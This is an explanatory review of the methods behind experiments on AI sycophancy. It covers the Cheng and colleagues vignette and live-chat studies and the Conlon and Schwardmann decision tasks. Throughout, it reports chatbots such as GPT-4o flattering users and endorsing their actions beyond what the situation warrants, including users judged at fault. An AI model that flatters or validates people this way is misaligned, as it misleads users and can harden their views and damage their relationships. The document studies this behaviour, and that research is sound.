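# Methodological limits of human-subject studies on the effects of AI sycophancy

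## What the experiments claim and how such claims are tested

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with, flatter or validate its user more than the facts or the situation warrant. Most research on it concerns chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce new text. Researchers began by measuring how often these models flatter users. Since 2025, they have also run experiments on how sycophancy affects users, testing whether people become more confident, treat others worse or come to rely on the chatbot.

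OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after acknowledging that the model had behaved sycophantically, according to *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). In March 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues), published in *Science*, reported that a single exchange with a sycophantic chatbot left people more certain they were in the right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

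### Agreeing with a claim, siding with a person

Suppose a woman called Nora has fallen out with a friend. The friend had spent weeks planning a birthday dinner, Nora cancelled an hour beforehand because she was tired, and they exchanged angry messages. That night Nora describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether she was in the right.

A chatbot can flatter a user by agreeing with a false statement or by approving of what she did. Suppose she writes that she cancelled plans a day ahead, but the messages she pasted in show that she cancelled an hour ahead. If the chatbot accepts her account, anyone can check the messages and see that it agreed with something false. But if it replies that she was right to put her own rest first, the timestamps can't settle whether that is true.

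Early research dealt with statements that can be checked. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described sycophancy as responses that "match user beliefs over truthful ones". In one test, they asked a model a factual question, replied to its correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and counted how often the model backed down. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines sycophantic agreement in terms of the user's claim c, the model's response y and the true answer t. Agreement is sycophantic when y = c but t ≠ c, as when a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model agrees. If the claim is true, so that y = c = t, the agreement is not sycophantic.

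Nora's question has no t. For cases like hers, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as preserving the user's face to excess, where face is the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. The researchers look for five behaviours. The chatbot might comfort Nora without any criticism, declare that she did nothing wrong, hedge so much that it gives no advice, suggest a walk when she ought to ring her friend, or accept her premise that the friend overreacted. A model can do some of this while contradicting what the user literally said. In an example from the *Science* paper by Cheng and colleagues, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

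Any definition of sycophancy as excessive affirmation is hard to apply because researchers must decide what counts as excessive. If a user is right in a quarrel, a chatbot that takes their side is giving good advice. In arithmetic, researchers can check the chatbot's response against the correct answer. For quarrels they need a substitute, and *Social Sycophancy* uses verdicts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. That is a sensible choice, but the verdicts reflect the norms of one particular group, who have also heard only one side. When participants bring their own real quarrels, there is usually no verdict, so a researcher may know that the chatbot affirmed someone without knowing whether the person deserved it.

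*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) doesn't define politeness, empathy or genuine agreement as sycophantic in themselves. Support becomes sycophantic when it displaces independent reasoning or needed correction. Under this definition, a chatbot can say "that sounds exhausting" without being sycophantic, but it probably is being sycophantic if it says "she should have understood" while knowing nothing about the friend.

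Researchers do not all use "sycophancy" in the same way. Ye and colleagues, after reviewing 70 papers, sort the behaviours by whether they concern the user's positions or the user as a person, and by whether they are explicit or implicit (a reply about a dispute with a friend that never mentions the friend's side would be implicit). *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that Lim and Lee changed "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two 2024 versions of the same paper. This matters for experiments on people because two studies of "sycophancy" may have exposed their participants to different behaviours.

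### The chain from affirmation to lasting harm

To claim that sycophantic chatbots do people lasting harm is to make several claims in a row. In Nora's case:

1. The chatbot affirms her: it tells her she was right to cancel.
2. Her judgement shifts. She is now surer of her case than she would otherwise have been.
3. She acts differently, and doesn't send the apology she would have sent.
4. The act has bad consequences: the friendship cools, and Nora is worse off for it.
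5. The change persists or accumulates. The friends never make up, or the same thing happens with the next quarrel and the one after that.

In a one-session experiment, researchers control the affirmation by writing the chatbot's instructions, and they can check it by having people rate the replies. They can also measure the shift in judgement a few minutes later. Action is harder to measure. Participants can take some actions before the session ends, such as writing a message to the friend or making a choice with money at stake, but it is much easier to ask Nora how likely she is to apologise, and her answer is a stated intention. The friend isn't in the study, so researchers don't learn how the friend reacted. A one-session study can't measure persistence because that requires a second measurement on a later day.

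How much the missing links matter depends on how many people go from each step to the next. In a made-up example, a chatbot makes 30 of 100 people like Nora surer of themselves, 10 of those 30 skip an apology they would have made, and 3 of those 10 damage a friendship. A questionnaire at the end of the session measures only the first step, so its results would be the same if 25 of the 30 went on to damage a friendship.

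Short experiments can also miss real effects. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) defines longitudinal effects as those that grow, or only appear, as people keep using a system. If each conversation shifts Nora's judgement by an amount too small to detect, a one-session study will find no effect, but two years of such conversations might still change how she deals with her friends. Null and positive results from a ten-minute session are both weak evidence about long-term effects, for much the same reason.

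Researchers don't have to observe every link in the chain. If they randomly assigned people to a sycophantic chatbot or a different one, and the first group had fewer friends a year later, that would be evidence of lasting harm even if nobody had measured certainty or counted apologies. It wouldn't show how the harm happened, though. The chain matters most when a study measures only the early links and someone has to infer the rest.

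### How an experiment turns a quarrel into numbers

Nora's case alone can't show how the chatbot affected her, because nobody can see how she would have felt without it. Experimenters therefore compare groups formed by *random assignment*. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to one of four conditions, three with chatbots that behaved differently and one with no chatbot. In groups that large, stubborn people and forgiving people are spread about evenly, so a sizeable difference afterwards is unlikely to be due to who was in which group.

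The outcome is often a rating on a *seven-point scale*. Nora, for example, might rate how far she was in the right from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Analysts usually treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, a convenient assumption that may be false. Nor does any fixed number of points correspond to a change in behavior, such as making an apology.

*Cohen's d* puts differences measured on various scales into a common unit by dividing the gap between two group means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the affirmed group averages 5.0, the other group averages 4.7, and the standard deviation is 1.5, then d = (5.0 − 4.7) / 1.5 = 0.2.

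By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped and one person is drawn at random from each group, a d of 0.2 means the person from the affirmed group scores higher about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. At 0.8, it is about 71 times. Readers who compare d across studies need to know the divisor. Ibrahim and colleagues divide by the spread of individual answers for outcomes measured once, and by the spread of people's averages for outcomes measured repeatedly. Averages usually vary less than single answers, so the same gap in points can produce a larger d.

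*Preregistration* means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. It guards against false positives from testing many outcomes. A researcher who tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 64 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result even if the chatbot has no effect (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Researchers do change their plans once data arrive, and preregistration lets readers see where. Ibrahim and colleagues list three deviations from their preregistered plan. In one, they left a starting measurement out of a statistical model because the question had been about AI chatbots in general, while the later ones were about the participant's own chatbot.

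### Three kinds of validity

A study can do all of this properly and still not support the claim in its abstract. The terms for explaining why go back to the methodologists Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, and *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science*, a set of guidelines for testing prevention programmes, uses them.

**Construct validity** is whether a manipulation or measure captures what it is named after. In Nora's case, the reply that took her side may also have been warmer and more enthusiastic than the other reply. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents an eight-item questionnaire on which people rate a chatbot separately for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. An instruction to "be sycophantic" could easily raise all three. If Nora then likes the chatbot better,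 she may be responding to its enthusiasm, in which case the study would have found a real effect but mislabelled it. Outcome measures have the same problem, since a high score for being "in the right" might reflect a considered judgement or just a better mood.

A study has **internal validity** if the difference between its groups, such as one group's greater confidence, was caused by what the chatbot wrote and not by something else that set the groups apart. Random assignment guards against differences that exist at the start but not those that develop later. Suppose each group starts with 200 people, and 60 of those whose chatbot challenges them quit in annoyance. The 140 who stay are probably more open to criticism than average, so the groups are no longer alike. Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call the problem of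 demand characteristics.

**External validity** is whether the result holds for other people, settings, systems and lengths of time. A participant might react differently on her own phone at midnight, using her usual chatbot and not being paid to take part. Improving external validity tends to weaken a study in other ways. Mitchell and colleagues point out that controlled trials can isolate causes, but people who chat on a schedule and know researchers are logging their conversations may not behave as they do on their own time.

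### Three questions that often run together

"Sycophantic AI is bad for people" can be an answer to at least three questions, and each needs a different comparison.

**Does sycophancy have any effect?** To test this, the chatbots should differ in sycophancy and in as little else as possible. Ibrahim and colleagues compare a sycophantic chatbot, which affirms the user's views, with a neutral one that takes no side, and in some of their studies they add a challenging one that questions the user. The neutral chatbot is needed because, if a study compared only the other two, a difference in outcomes could come from the affirmation, the challenge, or both.

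Testing whether using today's chatbots has that effect requires a default chatbot, left as the developer ships it, and a no-chat control group, who answer the same questions without talking to any chatbot. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set up an experiment with no chat, an ordinary chatbot, and the same chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic. They point out that comparing a sycophantic chatbot with an anti-sycophantic one cannot identify what talking to an AI does relative to deciding without one.

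The two answers can have opposite signs. Suppose (these numbers are invented too) that people like Nora rate their certainty that they are in the right at 5.0 out of 7 with no chat, 4.7 after an ordinary chatbot, and 5.2 after an extra-sycophantic one. Added sycophancy raises certainty by 0.5 compared with the ordinary chatbot, but using the ordinary chatbot lowers it by 0.3 compared with no chat. This could happen if the ordinary chatbot flattered Nora a little but also mentioned that her friend had probably paid a deposit on the table. "No chat" is also only one possible alternative, since without the chatbot Nora might have called her sister, who always takes her side.

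**Is the effect harmful over time?** Answering this requires later measurements and a view about what counts as harm. Greater certainty isn't harmful in itself. If Nora apologises for everything, and this time her friend really was unreasonable, a chatbot that makes her more certain she was right may have helped her. Some American legislative proposals include harm in the definition of sycophancy. Ye and colleagues cite California's SB 1119, which defines excessively sycophantic behaviour as behaviour likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice". Under that definition, the open question is which replies qualify as sycophantic, not whether sycophancy is harmful. An experimenter has to specify the replies first and then find out what happens to the people who read them.

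## Imagined conflicts and live conversations

Cheng and colleagues' *Science* paper reports three preregistered experiments with a total of 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined being someone else in a quarrel and read a reply the researchers had prepared. In the third, people talked to a live chatbot about a quarrel of their own. In all three, sycophantic replies made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, but the effect was much weaker when the quarrel was real.

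### The vignette studies

In a vignette experiment, participants imagine being in a written scenario. Cheng and colleagues adapted four posts from r/AmITheAsshole, choosing ones where Reddit users judged against the poster but GPT-4o took the poster's side. One poster's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the poster tells the family at Christmas, in the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. Another poster, who married into money, gives a cousin's fourteen-year-old daughter a Cartier ring and a designer purse, which infuriates the girl's mother, who had spent less.

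GPT-4o also wrote the replies, according to a preprint by Cheng and colleagues that describes the materials. They used two kinds of reply, neither of them neutral. The sycophantic reply was the model's own defence of the poster. For the other, they had the model argue for the opposite verdict in its usual style, using the human commenter's arguments. The version for the poster with the pregnant wife includes the line "your actions were poorly thought out".

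Each participant read one scenario and one reply, then wrote a short reaction and a message to the other person. Participants then indicated on seven-point scales how right or wrong their behaviour had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a single measure of willingness to repair.

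In both vignette studies, the researchers also *crossed* a second factor with the first, so that every combination had its own group. In study 2a, which had 804 participants, the second factor was style. Half the replies were warm and chatty ("Hey there") and half were neutral and machine-like, and each style had a sycophantic and a disapproving version. These four groups let the researchers test whether warmth by itself changes people's judgements, and whether taking the user's side has more effect when the reply is warm.

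They found no significant sign of either. Among people who read machine-like replies, sycophancy raised the feeling of being in the right by 2.07 points and lowered willingness to repair by 1.34. Warmth changed those effects by −0.07 and −0.21, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. The data are still consistent with warmth adding up to about 0.65 points to the effect on repair, but warmth can't be the source of that effect, because it appeared in full without warmth.

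That addresses the worry about warmth, but only part of the construct validity problem. The machine-like sycophantic reply about the pregnancy also calls the poster "thoughtful" and says they "should not feel guilty". So the researchers separated the verdict from chattiness but not from praise or reassurance. When a letter to *Science* raised such questions in July 2026, they agreed that disentangling the role of emotional validation was critical (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*).

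Study 2b, with 801 participants, reused the machine-like replies, all written by GPT-4o. The researchers labelled the reply as written by a person for some participants and by an AI for others. Participants thought better of the supposed human, rating its moral trustworthiness about a point higher, for example. But the label made no significant difference to how much the reply swayed them.

Participants who saw the adviser as more objective showed larger effects of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that apparent neutrality makes sycophancy worse. They may be right, but they didn't assign participants to see the adviser as objective. Participants formed that opinion after reading the reply, so those it had already persuaded may have been more inclined to call it objective.

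### The live chat

For study 3, the researchers needed people with conflicts to discuss, so they recruited 1,713 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. They showed them examples of four everyday conflicts: upsetting a partner over an ex or a friend, meddling in someone else's business, leaving someone out, and making someone uncomfortable by sharing good news. They kept only those who had been through something "very similar" to at least one example, which removed 881 people. Another 32 failed an attention check, leaving 800.

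Each participant described a conflict of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had hidden instructions to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both sets of instructions also included staying polite and empathic, and suggesting an action only if the user asked about one. Afterwards, participants filled in the same scales as in the vignette studies.

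### How much smaller the live effects were

The table gives the sycophantic group's average minus the disapproving group's, in points on a seven-point scale, with the percentage change in brackets.

| | Study 2a: imagined conflict, style varied | Study 2b: imagined conflict, label varied | Study 3: own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (+62%) | +1.53 (+43%) | +1.04 (+25%) |
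| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (−28%) | −1.03 (−21%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

In live conversations, the effect on feeling in the right is about half the effect in study 2a (1.04 / 2.04 = 0.51), and the effect on willingness to repair is about a third (0.49 / 1.45 = 0.34). Compared with study 2b, the live effects are about two thirds and half as large, respectively. All of these effects are statistically significant, and the researchers reached the same conclusions with models that don't assume equal steps on the scale.

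The published 95 per cent confidence intervals allow a rough estimate of Cohen's d. For willingness to repair in the live chat, the interval runs from −0.75 to −0.22. With two groups of about 400 people, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so d is about 0.49 / 1.9 = 0.26. The same method gives about 0.64 for feeling in the right. In study 2a, d is about 0.9 for repair and 1.2 for feeling in the right. By the usual convention, both effects in study 2a are large, while the live effect on repair is small.

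Dividing the differences by the percentages gives the disapproving groups' averages for feeling in the right, which are about 3.3 in study 2a, 3.6 in study 2b and 4.2 in study 3. Adding the differences back gives the sycophantic groups' averages, which are 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2. So people who heard that they were in the right felt in the right to nearly the same degree whether the quarrel was imaginary or their own. The difference between the groups was smaller for real quarrels almost entirely because people who heard that they were in the wrong were much less inclined to agree.

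Willingness to repair followed a different pattern, which the regression tables in Cheng and colleagues' preprint show more precisely than the rounded percentages. The disapproving group averaged about 5.2 in study 2a and 4.7 in study 3, while the sycophantic group averaged about 3.7 and 4.2. Both averages were closer to the middle in study 3, the live study.

Sycophancy had a weaker effect on how people saw their quarrels in the live chat than in study 2a, but it raised their opinion of the chatbot at least as much. In study 2a, participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies 0.42 points higher and their likelihood of using the model again 0.54 points higher. In the live chat, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.61. The gaps in trust were, if anything, also wider in the live chat.

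### Why the effect might have shrunk

People who have been through a quarrel usually already have a view of it. Nora had been exchanging angry messages with her friend for hours before she asked a chatbot. Someone reading about a stranger's Christmas has had only a minute to think, and the chatbot's opinion may be the only outside opinion they get. Prior conviction would explain why the disapproving chatbot was so much less effective in study 3. But personal stakes could also make a chatbot's agreement more persuasive, since someone who badly wants to be in the right has more reason to welcome it than someone playing a part. The researchers collected ratings only after the reply or chat, so they couldn't check whether people with firm views changed them less.

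Live participants also knew far more than the chatbot did. A vignette reader has the same few paragraphs as the chatbot, but someone discussing her own sister knows whether the sister takes offence at everything, and whether she herself did the same thing to her sister last year. A verdict based on a few typed messages should carry less weight with her, even if she has no emotional stake in the outcome. People in real quarrels usually have both the knowledge and the stake, so study 3 can't separate the effects of the two. Asking people to judge a quarrel between two of their close friends might separate them, because they would know both parties well and have less to defend.

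Another possibility is that the live replies were a weaker treatment. Everyone in a given vignette condition read the same text, while the live chatbot's replies varied, and some were presumably less pointed than others. I doubt this explains much.

The researchers checked the transcripts and found that the sycophantic version endorsed users' actions at a high rate in every round, while the other version did not. Live participants also got eight replies, while vignette readers got one. A weaker treatment should also have weakened the preference for the sycophantic chatbot, but it didn't.

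The live chatbot was instructed not to suggest an action unless the user asked about one, so the disapproving version could tell someone that she had behaved badly without mentioning an apology. This may have limited willingness to repair in the disapproving group, which might explain why the effect on repair shrank more than the effect on feeling in the right.

The studies also used different kinds of conflict. The vignettes came from cases where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. For the live study, the researchers looked for situations in which reasonable arguments could support either side, and participants then picked the incident and told it their own way. These participants may have been less at fault than the people in the vignettes. The kind of conflict clearly made a difference. People who had left someone out scored 0.67 points higher on willingness to repair than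 people who had meddled in someone's business, a bigger gap than the 0.49 points between the two chatbots.

Nobody can credit the gap to the format alone, because the researchers ran separate vignette and live-chat studies instead of randomly assigning people to one format or the other. The conflicts, the replies, what participants knew and the disapproving group's scores all differed between the studies. More than half of the people who signed up for the live study never reached the chat, because they had no matching conflict, while the vignette studies had no such filter.

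The two vignette studies show how much results can vary even when the format stays the same. Half the participants in study 2a read the machine-like replies that study 2b reused. The effect on feeling in the right was 2.07 points among these participants and 1.53 points in study 2b. The confidence intervals overlap, so some of the gap may be chance, but the gap is about half as large as the drop in the effect from study 2a to the live chat.

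A cleaner test would randomly assign participants from one pool to discuss either their own conflict or an imagined one, and to get either a single written reply or a full conversation. If the effect were smaller for participants' own conflicts in both formats, the likely cause would be their stakes in the conflict or their knowledge of it. A smaller effect in conversations, for both kinds of conflict, would suggest that the format was responsible.

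### What vignettes are good for

The main advantage of a vignette is control. Everyone in a condition reads the same words, so the researchers know exactly what participants responded to, and another team can repeat the test. Researchers can also easily change one feature at a time. Study 2b depended on this because it showed participants identical replies under different labels, and two people in separate live chats would never have received the same replies.

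The vignettes in studies 2a and 2b also came with an outside judgement that the poster was in the wrong. Study 3 had no such judgement, and for any participants who had behaved well, the "sycophantic" chatbot was correct and the other one was unfair. The live study therefore measures the effect of affirmation compared with disapproval, and only the vignette studies measure the effect of affirmation that other people thought undeserved. The Reddit judgements are open to dispute. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), their reply to the letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single human baseline is imperfect, but add that judgements from paid online workers gave similar results to Reddit's when they compared models with humans.

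Vignettes are also low-risk because the conflicts in them are imaginary. If a chatbot tells a participant that the poster was right to upset a sister-in-law, no real relationship suffers for lack of an apology.

People asked what they would do in an imagined situation may not know, or may not say. Researchers in other fields have tested this by comparing vignette answers with real conduct. Until 2003, many Swiss municipalities held referendums on which immigrants should become citizens, according to MIT News. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked survey respondents to judge hypothetical immigrants, and compared the effect of each attribute, such as country of origin, with its effect in the real votes.

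The most accurate survey design had respondents compare two immigrants side by side, and its estimates were within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average, as Hainmueller and colleagues report. Other designs were less accurate, so the result doesn't show that vignettes are accurate in general. Voting on a stranger's application is also fairly close to answering a survey question about one, but apologising to a friend is not close to answering a survey question about an apology.

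Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, got a much less encouraging result with moral choices. They gave people hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one to save several, then an apparently real choice between giving a mouse an electric shock and letting five other mice receive it. Participants didn't know the shock was fake. Their hypothetical answers did not predict what they did, but did predict how they felt and thought about the decision. A separate group that considered the mouse dilemma only as a hypothetical was twice as likely to refrain from shocking the single mouse as people who faced the real version.

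Bostyn suggested, in comments published by Medical Xpress (2018), that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they won't have to live with the consequences. *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019) reports that the real-life study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as about 0.15, so a shortage of participants doesn't fully explain the failure to predict behaviour. The group with the hypothetical mice was smaller, which makes the "twice as likely" figure less secure.

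These results are compatible because the researchers asked different questions. Hainmueller and colleagues asked whether changing a feature of the scenario has the same average effect in a survey as in life. Bostyn and colleagues asked whether a particular person's answer predicts that person's behaviour. A vignette could reproduce the average effect without predicting what each person would do. Cheng and colleagues' claim is about an average effect, so it is closer in logic to the Swiss study, but it is closer in subject matter to the mouse study, since both involve a moral choice that is awkward to carry out.

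*Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* notes that intentions may match behaviour more closely when little is at risk. That is a reason to expect a weaker match for apologies, since apologising can hurt someone's pride and the other person may refuse the apology. Study 3 doesn't settle the matter, because it ended with the same rating scales as the vignettes. It compares answers about an imagined quarrel with answers about a real one, and has no measure of actual behaviour comparable to the Swiss votes.

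### How lifelike the live chat was

Cheng and colleagues call study 3 "ecologically valid", meaning that its conditions resemble ordinary life, and say that it closely approximates how people use AI systems in the real world. It is certainly closer than the vignettes, because participants described something that had happened to them, in their own words, and could argue back. But the study differed from ordinary use in several ways that could have changed the results.

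Participants recalled past conflicts, whereas Nora asks a chatbot the same night, when she can still decide whether to apologize. If a participant who recalls leaving her brother off a guest list made up with him long ago, it isn't clear how she should interpret "I should do something after this incident to make it better." A chatbot can do little to change that rating for people whose quarrels are over, so the study may understate its effect on someone who is still deciding.

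The researchers also assigned the topic. Participants had to have a quarrel that matched one of four examples, and if several matched, the researchers picked one at random. There is no evidence that participants would have taken these quarrels to a chatbot. People who do ask for advice may be more uncertain than average and easier to sway, or they may want support for a decision they have already made.

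The chat took place inside a survey page, without the history or settings of a participant's usual chatbot. It opened with a scripted question and ran for eight rounds, while an ordinary user can stop after one answer or continue for as long as they like. The instructions also told participants that they could "direct the model to make judgments about the situation", which nudged them to ask who was right, when outside the study they might only have wanted help wording a text message.

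It is also unclear whether the chatbot behaved like a commercial one. To check, the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the experiment without the special instructions, and found that these models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did. This is useful evidence, but the conversations already contained the experimental chatbot's earlier answers, and the models might have behaved differently if they had started fresh.

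Ordinary chatbots also tend to be less blunt. When Cheng and colleagues put everyday advice questions to GPT-4o, they set aside 79 per cent of its replies because they neither explicitly endorsed nor rejected what the user had done. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models rarely told users they were "right" and usually put their support in neutral, academic-sounding language. One user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, and a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Such a reply might sway people less than a flat verdict, or it might sway them more because they don't notice the support.

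Some of the artificiality came from the researchers' choice of low-stakes conflicts, which they made to limit distress and avoid setting off harmful actions in the real world. That is a good reason, but the choice left out the quarrels in which a sycophantic chatbot could do the most damage.

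## Stated intentions and observed behaviour

Cheng and colleagues ended their live chat by asking people how willing they were to make amends. They did not follow anyone home to see who apologised. Other researchers have measured outcomes that come closer to conduct, and some have got different answers. In Nora's case, the possible measures run from furthest to closest as follows:

1. Nora rates herself, for example on how far she was in the right or how sure she is.
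2. She states an intention, such as how likely she is to apologise. Cheng and colleagues' measure of willingness to repair is of this kind.
3. She does something during the session that has no consequences afterwards. She might write a letter that nobody will send, or solve a puzzle, as participants did for Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.
4. She makes a choice that costs or earns her money. Conlon and Schwardmann used choices like this, and so did Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*.
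5. Some time later, she reports what she did. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, asked people two to three weeks after a chat whether they had followed the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues asked during their three-week trial about actions people had taken on the chatbot's advice and time they had spent with others.
6. Someone else records what she did. Her friend says whether an apology came, or researchers see the message go out. None of these chatbot studies has such a record.

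A measure can come close to observing behaviour but concern the wrong kind of behaviour. Choosing between a lottery ticket and a sure payment is a real act, but it may be poor evidence about apologies. Nora's rating of her own quarrel concerns the right subject, but she could give it and then act differently. The order of these measures is also open to dispute. A report made weeks later concerns her actual life, unlike a paid choice in a survey, but she may misremember or be less than truthful.

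### From intending to doing

The intention-behaviour gap is the difference between what people say they will do and what they do. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (2006), a meta-analysis by Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, is the usual reference for its size. It pooled 47 experimental tests in which a treatment had strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group, to see whether their behaviour changed too. On average, a change in intentions of d = 0.66 led to a much smaller change in behaviour, of d = 0.36.

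In the live chat, the effect on willingness to repair was about d = 0.26. If the ratio of 0.36 to 0.66 also applied there, the effect on actual apologising would be about d = 0.14, which is small but not negligible for something millions of people use.

The calculation isn't valid, though, because an average over many behaviours isn't a conversion rate for any one of them, and Webb and Sheeran drew heavily on health behaviours such as exercise. Someone who means to take up running needs nobody's cooperation and can try again next week. Nora may have one good chance to apologise, her friend might ring first, and she has to face the possibility of being rejected.

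The direction of the change also matters. Webb and Sheeran looked at treatments that strengthened an intention, and people often fail to act on a new intention because they forget, get busy or lose their nerve. A sycophantic chatbot weakens an intention to apologise, and Nora can carry out a decision not to apologise by doing nothing. This could make the gap between intention and behaviour smaller than usual. But some people who say they will apologise never do, and the chatbot doesn't change what they do by weakening their intention.

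Suppose 60 of 100 people intend to apologise, and 30 of those 60 would do so. A chatbot talks 10 of the 60 out of the intention. The number of apologies stays at 30 if none of the 10 would have apologised anyway, but falls to 20 if all of them would have. Stated intentions fall by 10 in both cases, so researchers need to observe behaviour to tell which has happened.

### Letters to the other person

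Cheng and colleagues report one observed behaviour, which is whether participants apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants whose adviser had disapproved of them, 75 per cent did so, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies.

The article doesn't report that anyone sent such a message. It describes participants writing them only in the vignette studies, where the other person was a fictional character, such as the sister-in-law who had recently miscarried.

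The letters still add evidence beyond the ratings. Participants wrote them in their own words, so the difference can't come from a habit of clicking near one end of a scale. The difference is also large, since 75 against 50 per cent converts by a standard method to a d of about 0.6, somewhat below the 0.9 for willingness to repair in study 2a.

Half of the participants in the sycophantic group still apologised or admitted fault. People often apologise to keep the peace even when they think they did nothing wrong, and the apology may be what matters to the friend. So a chatbot could make Nora much surer of herself but have a smaller effect on what she writes.

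Cheng and colleagues call this measure exploratory, so it lacks the protection of preregistration. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but an independent team should repeat the analysis with a scoring rule fixed in advance. Participants who read the disapproving reply could also have copied their admission of fault from it, since it told them that their "actions were poorly thought out".

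Participants in the live chat had real people to write to, and a researcher could offer to deliver their messages. This would bring the measure much closer to actual behaviour, but a chatbot's bad advice could then reach someone who never agreed to be in a study. Cheng and colleagues chose low-stakes conflicts to avoid this sort of risk.

### Choices with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific in March 2026 and gave each ten decision tasks, drawn at random from a set of 30. In 24 of the 30, participants' decisions could affect their earnings. The researchers adapted the tasks from an earlier economics study, so they couldn't choose tasks to suit a particular conclusion.

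In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The amount they sent would double, but it had a 10 per cent chance of being lost. In other tasks, they chose how many dull counting jobs to do at 25 cents each, divided money between a savings account and an investment fund, or worked out a tax bill, with a bonus for getting within $500 of the correct amount. The unpaid tasks included rating a policy that would raise both incomes and prices, and saying how much they would pay for two bags of coffee.

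For each task, participants first read the instructions, answered two comprehension questions and said which way they were leaning, for instance towards sending the stranger a little or a lot. The researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with a baseline chatbot set up to resemble ChatGPT, or a chat with a more sycophantic version, which had one extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Every participant experienced each condition at least three times. The chats lasted two and a half to four minutes and began with an editable, ready-made message telling the chatbot which way the participant leaned. Participants then made their decision.

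The main outcome is *polarisation*, the gap between the average choices of people who started out leaning in opposite directions. For example, without a chat, people leaning towards generosity might send $2.00 on average and people leaning the other way $0.80, a gap of $1.20. If the averages after a chat are $2.20 and $0.60, the chat has moved both groups further in the direction they already leaned and widened the gap to $1.60. To combine results measured in dollars, hours and percentages, Conlon and Schwardmann express them in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat.

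The baseline chatbot took the user's side. It agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised in all 30 tasks, and 62 per cent of the points it raised favoured the user's leaning. But its users' choices moved closer together, as the table shows. "Up" means towards the higher choice, such as sending more money, and all changes are relative to no chat.

| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
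|---|---|---|
| Share of its points favouring the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices of people leaning up | −0.113 | −0.012 |
| Change in choices of people leaning down | +0.103 | +0.021 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.216 (p < 0.001) | −0.033 (p = 0.34) |

With the baseline chatbot, the change was −0.113 standard deviations among people leaning up and +0.103 among people leaning down, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by 0.216. That is about a fifth of the gap without a chat, which was 1.03 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap roughly unchanged.

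That second result is null but fairly informative. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the standard error, is about −0.10 to +0.04, so the more sycophantic chatbot is unlikely to have widened the gap much on average. Compared with the baseline chatbot, however, adding sycophancy widened the gap by 0.18 standard deviations, as critics of sycophancy would expect, and cancelled most of the narrowing.

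Few researchers predicted this result. Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 experts recruited through the mailing lists of societies for experimental economics, decision research and human-computer interaction. Of these, 82.3 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. Only six predicted both that the chatbot would narrow the gap and that its sycophancy would make it do so less.

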